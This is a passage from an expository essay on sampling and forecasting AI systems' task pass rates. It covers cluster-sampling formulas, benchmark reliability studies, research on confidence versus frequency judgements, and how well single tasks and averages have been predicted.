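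*Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a lecture on survey design, gives a formula that covers both cases. It multiplies the first term by 1 − n/N, where N is the number of categories in the population, and the second by 1 − m/K, where K is the number of units in each category. If the tester includes all N categories, the first term disappears and the formula for equal strata remains. If there are ten categories, two at each of the five pass rates, and he draws three tasks from each of five categories, the standard deviation is 0.133. (The formula divides the sum of squared distances by N − 1 instead of N, which makes the variance between categories 0.044 here.)

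The correction for small categories, 1 − m/K, needs more care with AI tasks. It assumes that each unit has a fixed value, so that nothing remains uncertain once every unit is in the sample. With an AI system the attempt noise remains, so the correction applies only to the spread across tasks. Suppose there are only ten datasets, five tidy and five untidy, and the tester draws five of them. The variance of the pass rate on reports is then

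(1 − 5/10) × 0.10/5 + 0.15/5 = 0.04

The spread is 0.10 instead of 0.09 because the formula divides by K − 1. The standard deviation is 0.20, compared with 0.22 with very many datasets. Applying the correction to the attempt noise as well would give 0.16, which is too low.

### What another category costs

Covering more categories is always better for a given number of tasks, but it usually costs more. Survey designers often write the total cost of n categories with m tasks each as n × c₁ + n × m × c₂, as in *Optimal Compromise Allocation in Two-Stage …* (2013). c₁ is the cost of adding a category, such as the cost of finding someone who can say what counts as success, and c₂ is the cost of one more task.

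To find the best number of tasks per category, write B for the variance between categories and W for the average within-category noise. The variance is (B + W/m) / n and the cost is n(c₁ + m × c₂). When we multiply the two, n cancels:

variance × cost = B × c₁ + W × c₂ + B × c₂ × m + W × c₁ / m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

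best m = √((W / B) × (c₁ / c₂))

In the example, W/B is 0.20/0.04, or 5, so if a new category costs five times as much as a new task, the best number of tasks per category is five. The table shows what a tester can get for the price of 120 tasks.

| Tasks per category | Categories | Tasks in total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 0.082 |
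| 10 | 8 | 80 | 0.087 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.110 |

A hundred tasks from four categories estimate the pass rate no more precisely than twenty tasks from twenty different categories. Any number from three to ten tasks per category works about equally well, so the tester doesn't need to know the costs or variances precisely. If adding a category costs no more than adding a task, the formula gives 2.2 tasks per category.

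The optimum depends strongly on how much the categories differ. The lecture compares three populations of 1,250 units in 25 clusters, with a new cluster costing ten times as much as a new unit. The best number of units per cluster is about 2 when the clusters are most distinct and about 17 when they are least distinct. If the formula gives more units than a cluster contains, the tester should take every unit in that cluster. If it gives more clusters than exist, the tester should sample from every cluster, which makes the clusters strata.

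AI systems' scores can vary widely between kinds of work. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI models, each with two sets of supporting software, on 54 benchmarks. They estimated a variance of 0.0485 between benchmarks, three quarters of the variance in benchmark scores that remained after accounting for the model and the software. The 0.04 in the example is therefore plausible for very varied work, but categories within one job may differ less than these benchmarks, which range from mathematics to finance.

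### Why one task per category is too few to measure the noise

With one task per category, a tester can estimate the population pass rate but not how much results vary within a category. A single result puts a category's pass rate at 0% or 100%, and the estimated variance, p(1 − p), is zero either way. If the system fails to move a report but succeeds in making a chart, the tester can't tell whether moving reports is harder or whether this report was unusually awkward to move.

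Drawing a second task from each category lets the tester estimate the average noise. Two results from the same category differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the estimate is half the share of categories whose two results differ. In the example, two of the five pairs should differ on average, and half of 2/5 is 0.20. Five pairs give only a rough estimate.

The harm from the missing estimate depends on which categories the claim covers. If the five categories are a random sample from many, the variance among the single results estimates the total of 0.24, and dividing it by five gives the correct variance of the pass rate. The tester still doesn't know how much of the 0.24 comes from differences between categories, so he can't work out how many tasks to draw from each next time. If there are only five categories, the same calculation gives 0.25/5 on average, while the true variance is 0.20/5,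 so he would report a standard deviation of about 0.22 instead of 0.20.

A tester who can run only one task per category can pair categories he expects to be equally hard and treat each pair as one category with two tasks. Pairing the categories with pass rates of 50% and 60% gives an expected noise estimate of 0.25, close to their true average noise of 0.245. If he mistakenly paired the categories with pass rates of 30% and 90%, the expected estimate would be 0.33, while their true average noise is 0.15.

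### Averaging forecasts instead of results

If the AI systems do not exist yet, nobody can test them on the tasks, but forecasters can estimate the probability of success on each drawn task. The average of these probabilities is a forecast of the pass rate. It varies less from sample to sample than a pass rate does, because a probability already accounts for chance in whether an attempt succeeds. If a forecaster knew every success probability, the average would vary only because different samples contain different tasks, as a pass rate would with unlimited attempts at each task.

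Real forecasters make errors, which we can divide into two parts:

forecast for a task = success probability + general bias + error on that task

Suppose the forecaster's errors on single tasks, such as overlooking that a particular dataset needs cleaning, are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.10. The forecasts then have a variance of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 across tasks, and averaging over M tasks divides this variance by M. If he is also too optimistic about AI by 12 percentage points on every task, the average will be too optimistic by 12 percentage points, however large M is.

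| Tasks | Standard deviation of the average forecast | Typical distance from the population pass rate (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.12 |

With a hundred tasks, the average forecast looks precise but is still typically 12 points off. The average of Ho's three forecasts is about 8%, with a standard error of only 1.7 points. Even if he had drawn the tasks at random, the standard error would measure how much the average might change with other tasks, not whether he is too pessimistic about AI.

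Some biases affect only one category. A forecaster may overrate AI at writing but judge its charts correctly, and he would make the same mistake on any writing tasks he added. If the biases for the five categories are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, they contribute an error with a standard deviation of 0.10/√5, or about 0.045, to the overall forecast, no matter how many tasks he considers in each category.

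Averaging forecasts from more people reduces the error caused by each person's own biases. If these biases are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.12, they contribute a standard deviation of 0.054 to the average of five forecasts. Averaging does not reduce a mistake that all five people share, such as expecting the same breakthrough too early, just as it does not for Clemen and Winkler's advisers.

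### More tasks or more benchmarks

Researchers who compare AI agents also have to choose between more tasks and more kinds of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* studies this choice using results from 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results, and thirteen from Harbor-Index, a set of difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues assembled. The nine leaderboard benchmarks provide almost 30,000 attempts by 54 AI models, with a model counted separately for each setting of how long it reasons. Each model ran in one or more scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions.

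The method is generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing. A statistical model splits the variation in the log-odds of success into parts that belong to the AI model, the task, the scaffold, the benchmark, and combinations of these. One such part is the tendency of some AI models to do especially well with a particular scaffold. The reliability of a ranking is

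reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + variance of errors that can change their order)

The reliability lies between 0 and 1. Once the researchers have estimated the parts, they can calculate what it would be with other numbers of tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks.

More tasks reduce only the errors that vary from task to task. If a model works especially well with one scaffold, testing it on more tasks with that scaffold won't remove the advantage from its score. The researchers calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. The largest gain, from 0.57 to 0.67, would be on an airline customer service benchmark with 50 tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks on real websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete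 systems, each a model with its scaffold, already had reliabilities of 0.935 or more, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what the researchers want to measure.

For ranking models across varied work, the projected reliability was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over nine. These projections come from a statistical model fitted to data from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. They also treat the benchmarks as interchangeable draws from a larger collection, although the results depended heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which distinguished the models best.

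The researchers also drew random tasks from each of the nine benchmarks 500 times and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all tasks.

| Tasks per benchmark | Average rank correlation with the full ranking | Same model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 76% |
| 15 | 0.93 | 83% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99% |

The first few tasks again contribute most. However, the full ranking includes the drawn tasks, so some agreement is inevitable. A high correlation also doesn't show that the full ranking is correct.

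A sample that ranks models reliably can still give poor estimates of their pass rates. If its tasks happen to be unusually hard, every model's pass rate will be too low, but the order of the models may not change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* therefore also calculates the reliability of the scores themselves, which counts such shifts as errors. On all nine benchmarks it was lower than the reliability of the ranking, and on several it was close to zero.

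Low reliability doesn't necessarily mean that the pass rates are imprecise, because reliability depends on how large the error is relative to the differences between models. If every pass rate has a standard error of 5 points, the reliability is 0.94 when the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.50 when that standard deviation is 5 points. The standard error is a better guide for forecasting one system's pass rate.

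Very few tasks can be enough for a ranking. Shi and colleagues ranked 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 52 benchmarks with at least ten tasks each. Rankings based on three tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.92 with rankings based on all the tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.99 on WideSearch to 0.75 on CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied.

They chose those three tasks after seeing the results, though, and picked the ones that agreed best with the average over the whole benchmark. Some of the agreement must come from this choice, since some benchmarks had hundreds of tasks to pick from and the researchers checked the ranking on the same 16 systems they had used to pick the tasks. A tester who draws three tasks before seeing any results should expect less agreement. The chosen tasks might also give the wrong pass rate, because tasks that separate strong systems from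 weak ones can be harder or easier than the average task.

The 82 tasks in Harbor-Index come from a separate selection. Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks and kept only those on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts, then removed or repaired faulty ones. The best system they tested passed 28% of the final set. Because these tasks were chosen to be difficult, that figure does not estimate the pass rate on the original 6,627.

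## How people judge one case and a proportion of cases

A forecaster can estimate directly how many of the tasks will succeed instead of averaging his forecasts for single tasks. Firms that forecast demand have the same choice. Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, in *The Sum and Its Parts*, give the example of a retailer that needs a forecast for each store and another for the region.

Judging each task separately and estimating the number of successes directly should give the same total, because the expected number of successes is the sum of the tasks' probabilities. In experiments, people who use both methods usually give different answers, and the direct estimate is usually lower. Psychologists disagree about why, and the lower answer is not always better.

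### Confidence in single answers, and estimates of how many are right

Most of the evidence comes from quizzes. In a typical question, participants choose which of two cities has more inhabitants and say how confident they are in their answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. People are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the share of answers they get right.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz for both kinds of judgement. The students answered 350 questions, giving their confidence after each one and estimating after every 50 how many of those 50 they had got right. Fifty of the questions came from an earlier general-knowledge quiz, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the other 300, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more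 than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about every pair. They then repeated the experiment with 97 new students and a new random draw of 21 cities. This time, only some of the students made their estimates over 50 questions, and the last column of the table uses only theirs.

| Questions | Share right | Average confidence | Estimated share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general knowledge | 53% | 67% | 51% |
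| First experiment, random cities | 72% | 71% | 53% |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 56% | 72% | 52% |
| Second experiment, random cities | 75% | 78% | 64% |

On the general-knowledge questions, the students were overconfident about single answers, but their estimates of how many they had got right were close. On the cities, their confidence in single answers was about right, but their estimates were much too low, by about nine answers in 50 in the first experiment. Asking for a number out of 50 therefore led the students to give lower figures, which were more accurate for the general-knowledge questions and less accurate for the cities.

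Both kinds of judgement changed too little with the difficulty of the questions. In the first experiment, the share of right answers was 19 points higher for the cities than for general knowledge, but average confidence was only 4 points higher and the estimated share only 3 points higher. In the second experiment, the estimates were somewhat better, rising by about 12 points.

The average estimate on general knowledge was accurate because individual errors cancelled out. In the first experiment, 44 students underestimated their score, 35 overestimated it, and one got it exactly right. On the city questions, 71 of the 80 underestimated their score.

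Other researchers, including Sniezek and Buckley (1991), also found that people's estimates of their overall accuracy tend to be lower than their confidence in single answers. Stone, Rittmayer and colleagues (2011) found the same effect for physical skills in *Demonstrating and eliminating the aggregation effect in physical skill tasks*. People tossing rings, ping-pong balls or basketballs were more confident when they predicted the result of each toss than when they predicted how many of a set of tosses would succeed.

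### Why the two answers differ

Gigerenzer and his co-authors think people draw on different experience when they judge a single answer than when they judge how many of their answers were right. To decide which of two German cities is larger, someone might recall whether each has a football team in the top division, the Bundesliga. Among the larger West German cities, when only one of a pair had such a team, that city had more inhabitants in 91% of cases. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. But when asked how many of their last 50 answers were right, they think about how well they usually do in quizzes instead of reviewing the football teams.

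Kahneman and Lovallo made a related distinction in 1993. A forecaster who takes the inside view thinks about the details of the case, such as the plan for a project and the obstacles it might meet. Taking the outside view means looking at how similar projects turned out. Ho took an inside view when he looked at why an AI agent invented Substack footnotes, and something closer to an outside view when he extended METR's trend. A question about a proportion might encourage the outside view because it presents each case as one of many.

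The students' estimates and explanations support the idea that they were using different information. At the end of each experiment, they estimated the percentage of correct answers among those they had called 100% certain. In the first, their average estimate was 93%, and the true figure was 89%. In the second, 67 of the 97 students gave a figure below 100%, although the researchers had told them that all these answers should be right. When the researchers pointed this out, most students explained that they had been certain of each answer but knew that some would turn out wrong, without knowing which.

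The gap between average confidence and the estimated share of correct answers shrinks when the set is small. In the second experiment, some students estimated how many they had got right after every two questions instead of every 50. On general knowledge, the gap was 19 points with sets of 50 and 7 points with sets of two. On the cities, it was 16 and 3 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people can still remember how confident they were in each of two answers, and use this in their estimate. In Treadwell and Nelson's *Availability of Information and the Aggregation of Confidence in Prior Decisions* (1996), smaller sets did not eliminate the gap either.

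People disagree about whether it is a mistake to give two different answers. Some theorists, such as Richard von Mises, held that probabilities apply only to long series of events. On this view, confidence in a single answer can't be compared with a share of right answers, so a gap between them isn't a mistake. Forecasters, though, usually accept that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. The students in the second experiment were told to use percentages this way. On general knowledge, their average confidence was still 72%, while they expected to have got only 52% right. If they used the percentages as instructed, at least one of these figures must be wrong.

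### Trick questions

The students' overconfidence on general knowledge may have come from how the questions were chosen. Quiz writers like surprising answers. Rome is farther north than New York, and almost everyone gets this wrong. Quiz writers are much less likely to ask whether Berlin is farther north than Rome. Guessing from climate works for most pairs of cities, so people can reasonably be fairly confident in such guesses. But if a quiz contains mostly exceptions, they will be wrong more often than they expect.

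Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to show that the subject of the questions was not responsible for the overconfidence. They picked 50 city questions that the students had found as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the students were just as overconfident on these. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers used the students' own results to pick the questions. Any set of questions chosen because many people got them wrong tends to make those people look overconfident.

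In 1994, Juslin also tested the explanation with randomly drawn questions and found almost no overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson made a larger comparison in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), using results from 130 groups of people who had answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. They counted a set of questions as random only if the original researchers reported defining a population, such as all the countries in the world, and drawing from it at random.

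| | Selected questions (95 groups) | Random questions (35 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident about selected and random questions, but they got fewer of the selected ones right. On random questions, the typical group was only 3 points too high or too low, so the small average error isn't just the result of large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

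Griffin and Tversky (2012) offered another explanation in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, first published in 1992. They argued that people pay too much attention to how strong evidence looks and too little to its weight, or how reliable it is. For example, one flawless report from an AI system is strong evidence that the system is good at reports, but a single report has little weight. People would then be overconfident when strong evidence has little weight, and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot of weight.

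They also pointed out that people are usually more overconfident on hard questions, and that the randomly drawn city questions were easier than the general-knowledge ones, so difficulty could explain the difference between the two sets. When they asked people to compare American states, people got 68% right on population, 51% on voting rates and 49% on education, and were overconfident.

Juslin and colleagues checked this by comparing sets of equal difficulty. They matched the 12 random sets on which people got less than 70% right with selected sets that had the same share of right answers. On average, people got 65% right in both groups. They were overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and by 5 points on the random ones. So how the questions were chosen matters, but it doesn't explain all the overconfidence on hard questions.

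Part of the remainder is probably statistical. If people get half the questions right by guessing, their average confidence can't be below 50%, because the scale starts there, so any random error in how they use the scale will make them look overconfident. Also, when the same results are used to measure difficulty and overconfidence, a set that happens to contain many questions people get wrong will look harder and its participants will look more overconfident, even if they have no general bias.

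Across all 35 random sets, the trend implied that people would be overconfident by 12 points when they got half the questions right. Juslin and his co-authors corrected for both problems in the 17 sets from their own laboratory and got a figure of only 3 points. They warn that the corrections rest on several assumptions, and that errors in these assumptions could add up.

Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, concluded that using representative questions does not remove all overconfidence, and Sieck and Merkle (2006) still treated its cause as controversial. Juslin and his co-authors limit their conclusion to general knowledge and note that people may well be too optimistic about their abilities or their future. Predicting how a project will go is closer to these judgments than to answering general knowledge questions.

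### When asking for a proportion did not help

Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, studied the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their projects to go faster or better than they do. Students made predictions about their own real projects, either about single projects or about how many of a set would turn out as planned. When different students answered the two kinds of question, their answers differed little. Both groups were too optimistic, and neither kind of prediction was much help in telling how the projects would go.

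When the same students answered both questions, their predictions for the set were clearly more cautious but still too optimistic, possibly because people who have just judged several projects one by one notice that they can't all go well. People who get only the question about the set may imagine a typical project going to plan and answer on that basis. To take an outside view, they have to think about how their earlier projects went, and the wording of the question doesn't make them do that.

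Griffin and Buehler also tested overconfidence in general knowledge and the neglect of base rates (how common something is in general) when people predict which category a case belongs to. They concluded that predictions about sets were no more accurate than predictions about single events. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, rejected the suggestion that he had expected otherwise. He wrote that he had proposed models that predict when frequency judgements are accurate, and had not claimed that asking about frequencies removes every bias. His results on the city questions are an example of inaccurate frequency judgements.

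Asking only about the whole set also loses information about which cases are more likely to succeed. Treadwell and Nelson found that people gave lower estimates when they judged sets of answers, but were consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when they judged the answers one at a time.

Base rates can directly change how people judge a single case. Stone and colleagues eliminated the difference between the two kinds of judgement in two of their three experiments by bringing in base rates for the individual tosses. They think people normally judge a single toss mostly by its own features and a set of tosses mostly by how good they are at the game in general. If so, a forecaster who first looks up how often similar attempts have succeeded and then judges a single case could get much of the benefit of a proportion question.

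### Forecasting tasks

None of these experiments asked people how many of a set of tasks an AI system would complete, and none compared language models' forecasts in the two formats. The ring tosses come closest because each attempt either succeeded or failed, but people were predicting their own success. Someone forecasting an AI system's results may have no reason to overrate it, and might even hope it fails. So we can't assume that a direct forecast of the pass rate will be lower or more accurate than the average of forecasts for single tasks.

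The effect of selection should carry over more easily, because it doesn't depend on whose performance is being judged. Suppose one in six of the client datasets that look tidy at a glance has hidden errors. The AI system succeeds on 90% of the tidy ones and 30% of those with hidden errors, or 80% overall. A forecaster who has learned this from experience will forecast 80% for each dataset that looks tidy. If a tester draws such datasets at random, the forecasts will be right on average. But if the tester prefers tricky ones, so that half of them have hidden errors, the pass rate will be 60%, and the forecaster will look overconfident by 20 points.

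Trick questions about the future are harder to pick. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a 1987 study in which Ronis and Yates compared general-knowledge questions with predictions of upcoming basketball games. People got more of the general-knowledge questions right, but were more overconfident about them. Nobody could have picked the games for their surprising results, because the games hadn't been played yet. Similarly, a tester can't pick the tasks that next year's AI systems will unexpectedly fail, but can still pick tasks that today's systems fail, as Ho partly did.

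The limits of the percentage scale also bias forecasts when the AI system will fail at nearly everything. Suppose each of a hundred tasks has a 2% chance of success, and the forecaster's impression is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low. He says 12% when it is too high, but he can't say −8% when it is too low, so he says 0%. His average forecast is then 6%, and he expects six successes instead of two. Adding more tasks of this kind doesn't remove the bias, because the errors no longer cancel. For tasks that the system almost always completes, the 100% limit makes his forecasts too low.

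A forecaster can use the difference between the two formats to check his work. Suppose his forecasts for twenty datasets average 70%, which means fourteen successes, but he expects only eleven when he considers the set as a whole. He should find out why before he publishes either figure. He may have forgotten that some datasets usually turn out to have hidden errors, or he may be basing the lower figure on an older and weaker system. If the record of similar reports supports eleven, he can lower the individual forecasts but keep their order, which preserves what he knows about which datasets are harder. He can also do what the students did and ask how many of the tasks he has called certain will succeed.

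## How well single tasks and aggregates have been predicted for AI systems

Researchers often predict how a large language model will perform by extending the trend from smaller ones. In a January 2024 paper, David Owen compared how well this works for averages over many tests and for single tests. Over a tenfold increase in computing power, his predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tests, were off by 6 percentage points on average. For single tests from BIG-Bench, the larger collection they came from, the average error was 18 points.

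### Where the gap between 6 and 18 points comes from

Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) tested whether the scores of weaker models could predict those of stronger ones, using 36 models of different sizes built on 11 architectures. Two models trained with the same computing power can differ in quality because one has a better balance between its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Owen therefore estimated each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and calculated how much computing power a perfectly balanced model would need to reach the same loss. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models' scores, extended it, and compared it with the stronger models' scores. Because the stronger models already existed, this was a back-test rather than a true forecast.

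Each "task" in BIG-Bench is a category of questions, such as working out dates. With 250 questions, luck in the attempts would give the score a standard deviation of at most 3.2 points, so most of the 18-point error must come from the curve. The comparison is between categories and an average over categories, so it doesn't measure how well anyone could predict one attempt at one question.

Averaging alone could produce a gap of this size. If the errors on the 23 tests were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the error of the average would be about 18/√23, or just under 4 points. Nine independent tests would give Owen's 6 points (18/√9). By the formula for the equivalent number of independent results, 23 tests are equivalent to nine independent ones if their errors have a correlation of about 0.07. The calculation is rough because the 18 points cover more tests than BIG-Bench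 Hard contains, and because Owen fitted a separate curve to the average instead of averaging his predictions for single tests.

Fitting a curve to the average can work better than fitting one to each test, because models sometimes improve suddenly on a single test. Imagine 20 tests on which scores jump from 0% to 100%, with the jumps evenly spaced over two tenfold increases in computing power. After the first tenfold increase, models pass ten of the tests, and the average has climbed steadily to 50%. Extending that line correctly predicts 100% after the second. Someone who extends each test's curve separately will predict that the average stays at 50%, because the curves for the remaining ten tests are still flat at 0%.

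Epoch AI reports that errors on single tests were below 10 points for more than half of the tests but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tests. If the 18-point average covers the same extrapolations, the remaining tests were off by more than 26 points on average. Even so, the predictions for single tests were clearly better than chance.

### Averages that were harder to predict

An average is easier to extrapolate only if it already shows a trend. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models with up to one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion. The table gives some of the prediction errors as percentages of the true score.

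| Kind of benchmark | Errors on single benchmarks | Error on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | SocialIQA 0.4%, MMLU 4.3%, ARC Challenge 9.7% | 0.8% (19 benchmarks) |
| Code | HumanEval 9.2%, MBPP 23.6% | 29.5% (4 benchmarks) |
| Maths | Minerva MATH 11.9%, GSM8K 38.6% | 46.0% (6 benchmarks) |
| All | – | 2.3% (30 benchmarks) |

The average over all 30 benchmarks was easier to predict than most of the single benchmarks in the results, but the averages for maths and code were harder to predict than either of the single benchmarks shown beside them. Small models can hardly do maths and code problems, so their scores show little trend to extrapolate, and averaging several such benchmarks doesn't create one.

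One remedy is to measure the probability the model gives the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts answering correctly. With this measure, the error in predicting the maths average fell from 46% to 5%. But the 5% is the error in predicting the new measure, which a forecaster would still have to convert into a pass rate.

Another remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues measured noise by how much a model's score changes between versions saved near the end of its training, and signal by how far apart different models' scores are. They then ranked the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by signal-to-noise ratio. When they kept only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios, scores were less noisy than on the full test, and the order of two small models matched the order of their larger counterparts 2.6% more often.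 On AutoBencher, a benchmark of questions written by a language model, keeping only six parts improved this agreement by 5%.

This helps a developer who has to choose between two models, but the pass rate over 16 subjects may differ from the rate over all 57. Leaving out the other 41 would be less of a problem if the noisy subjects were the ones with faulty questions, but the evidence for that is weak. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most question errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratio, compared with about seven expected by chance.

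### Predicting which coding tasks an agent will complete

Several studies from 2026 predict results on single tasks. They mostly report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Half of the client datasets are tidy, with a 90% chance of an acceptable report, and half are untidy, with a 30% chance. Here is how three forecasters would score on them.

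| Forecast | AUC | Brier score | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every dataset | 0.50 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 90% if tidy, 30% if untidy | 0.81 | 0.15 | 60% |
| 70% if tidy, 10% if untidy | 0.81 | 0.19 | 40% |

Even a forecaster who knows every success probability has an AUC of only 0.81, because the result of each attempt is partly luck. The last forecaster does better on single tasks than the first by both measures, but his expected pass rate is 20 points too low. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a good AUC is no evidence that someone can forecast a pass rate.

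Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks in which an AI agent had to fix a problem in a software project. The agent, built on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had tried each task 4.8 times on average. The researchers described the tasks with 54 features, such as the number of files in the project and the number of separate places the correct solution changes. They trained a statistical model on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest.

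When the model predicted whether at least one attempt at a task would succeed, it had an AUC of 0.863 and a Brier score of 0.129. Predicting 67.5% for every task, the share on which some attempt succeeded, would have given a Brier score of 0.219. The features explained 41% of the variance in the tasks' pass rates, which reduces the typical error on one task only from 46 percentage points to 35.

Ignoring the features therefore makes forecasts much less accurate for a single task and somewhat less accurate for a short list. For the pass rate over ten known tasks from this collection, the typical error would be about 14 points without the features and 11 with them, if the errors on different tasks are independent. The features matter much less for a large random sample, because the hard and easy tasks balance out.

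Someone forecasting a new task may not have all these features, because many describe the correct solution, which nobody has until the problem is solved. The wording of the request alone gave an AUC of 0.599, while features of the project alone gave 0.839. A forecaster can look up the project features in advance, but the 45,769 tasks come from only 1,553 projects, and Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, not by project. Their model could therefore learn from other tasks in the same project how well the agent does there, and it might do worse on a project it had never seen.

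Repeated attempts at each of these tasks usually had the same result. All attempts succeeded on 49.8% of tasks and all failed on 32.5%; the other 17.7% had mixed results. The variance of the pass rates implies that differences between tasks account for roughly four-fifths of the variance of a single result, and chance variation between attempts accounts for the other fifth. A forecaster therefore gains more from finding out which tasks are hard than from knowing how chance will affect an attempt.

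Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that the share of tasks with mixed results also depends on the number of attempts. If a task has a 90% chance of success, the results include both a success and a failure 18% of the time with two attempts and 65% of the time with ten. In two collections with ten attempts per task, 41% and 35% of the tasks had mixed results.

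Their paper also explains that a forecaster can get a high AUC without being able to predict which attempts at a given task will succeed. An agent solved one programming task in nine out of ten attempts and another in one out of ten. Someone who predicts each task's success rate for every attempt at it gets an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task the AUC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same forecast. Programs that monitor an agent and try to predict early whether it will fail did little better, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task.

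### New tasks, new benchmarks and new systems

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested predictions for many agents at once. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

An agent whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of completing it. The researchers estimated the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions, solutions, test programs and surrounding code. As a baseline, they used each agent's average success rate on other tasks as its predicted chance of completing a new one. The baseline's AUC is above 0.5 because it distinguishes strong agents from weak ones, though it treats all tasks alike. The last column shows the AUC of a model fitted to all the results, including those it was supposed to predict.

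| Benchmark | Baseline | With task features | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, predictions from the problem statement alone had an AUC of 0.786. This is less discouraging than Al-Haque and Johnson's result for wording, perhaps because a language model judged the statement's meaning, whereas their features were mostly counts of things like pronouns and clauses.

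Predictions were worse when the training data included no tasks from the benchmark. After training on three other benchmarks, the best version had an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs faster. The method requires existing results for a language model, so it can't predict the results of a future one.

A forecaster could still use the estimated difficulties and add his own forecast of future ability. In the datasets example, raising the system's ability by 1 increases its chance of passing from 90% to 96% on tidy datasets and from 30% to 54% on untidy ones, which raises the pass rate from 60% to 75%. If he expects this improvement and it doesn't happen, his ranking of the datasets will be as good as before, but his forecast of the pass rate will be 15 points too high, however many datasets he has examined.

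### The milestones of the 2016 survey

Human forecasts of single tasks have a longer record. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers how many years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing Python code. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the median answers with what AI could do about six years later.

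By his estimate, the experts expected about nine of the milestones to have happened, and he judged that ten had, so their forecast of the share was off by only 3 percentage points. Some of this was luck, because even if they had given every milestone exactly the right probability and the results were independent, the count would typically differ from the expected number by about two.

The experts were less accurate about which milestones would happen. Levermore gives them a Brier score of 0.21. Giving every milestone a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored almost the same, 0.216. The scoring put the experts at a disadvantage, though. For example, they gave Python code a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and Levermore counted this as a 10% chance within five and a half years. They also had some idea which milestones were more likely. When Levermore shuffled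 their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, though the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

The experts' final Brier score in Levermore's article is 0.21, although one copy still gives 0.19. Levermore first judged that AI could beat the best StarCraft players but could not explain its own moves in games, and then reversed both judgements. The two reversals cancelled out in the total, so the number of tasks AI was judged able to do stayed at ten. The Brier score rose because the experts had given AI only a 10% chance of being able to explain its moves. The StarCraft reversal did not affect the score because their forecast was 50%. One disputed judgement out of 32 was therefore enough to change the score on single tasks noticeably.

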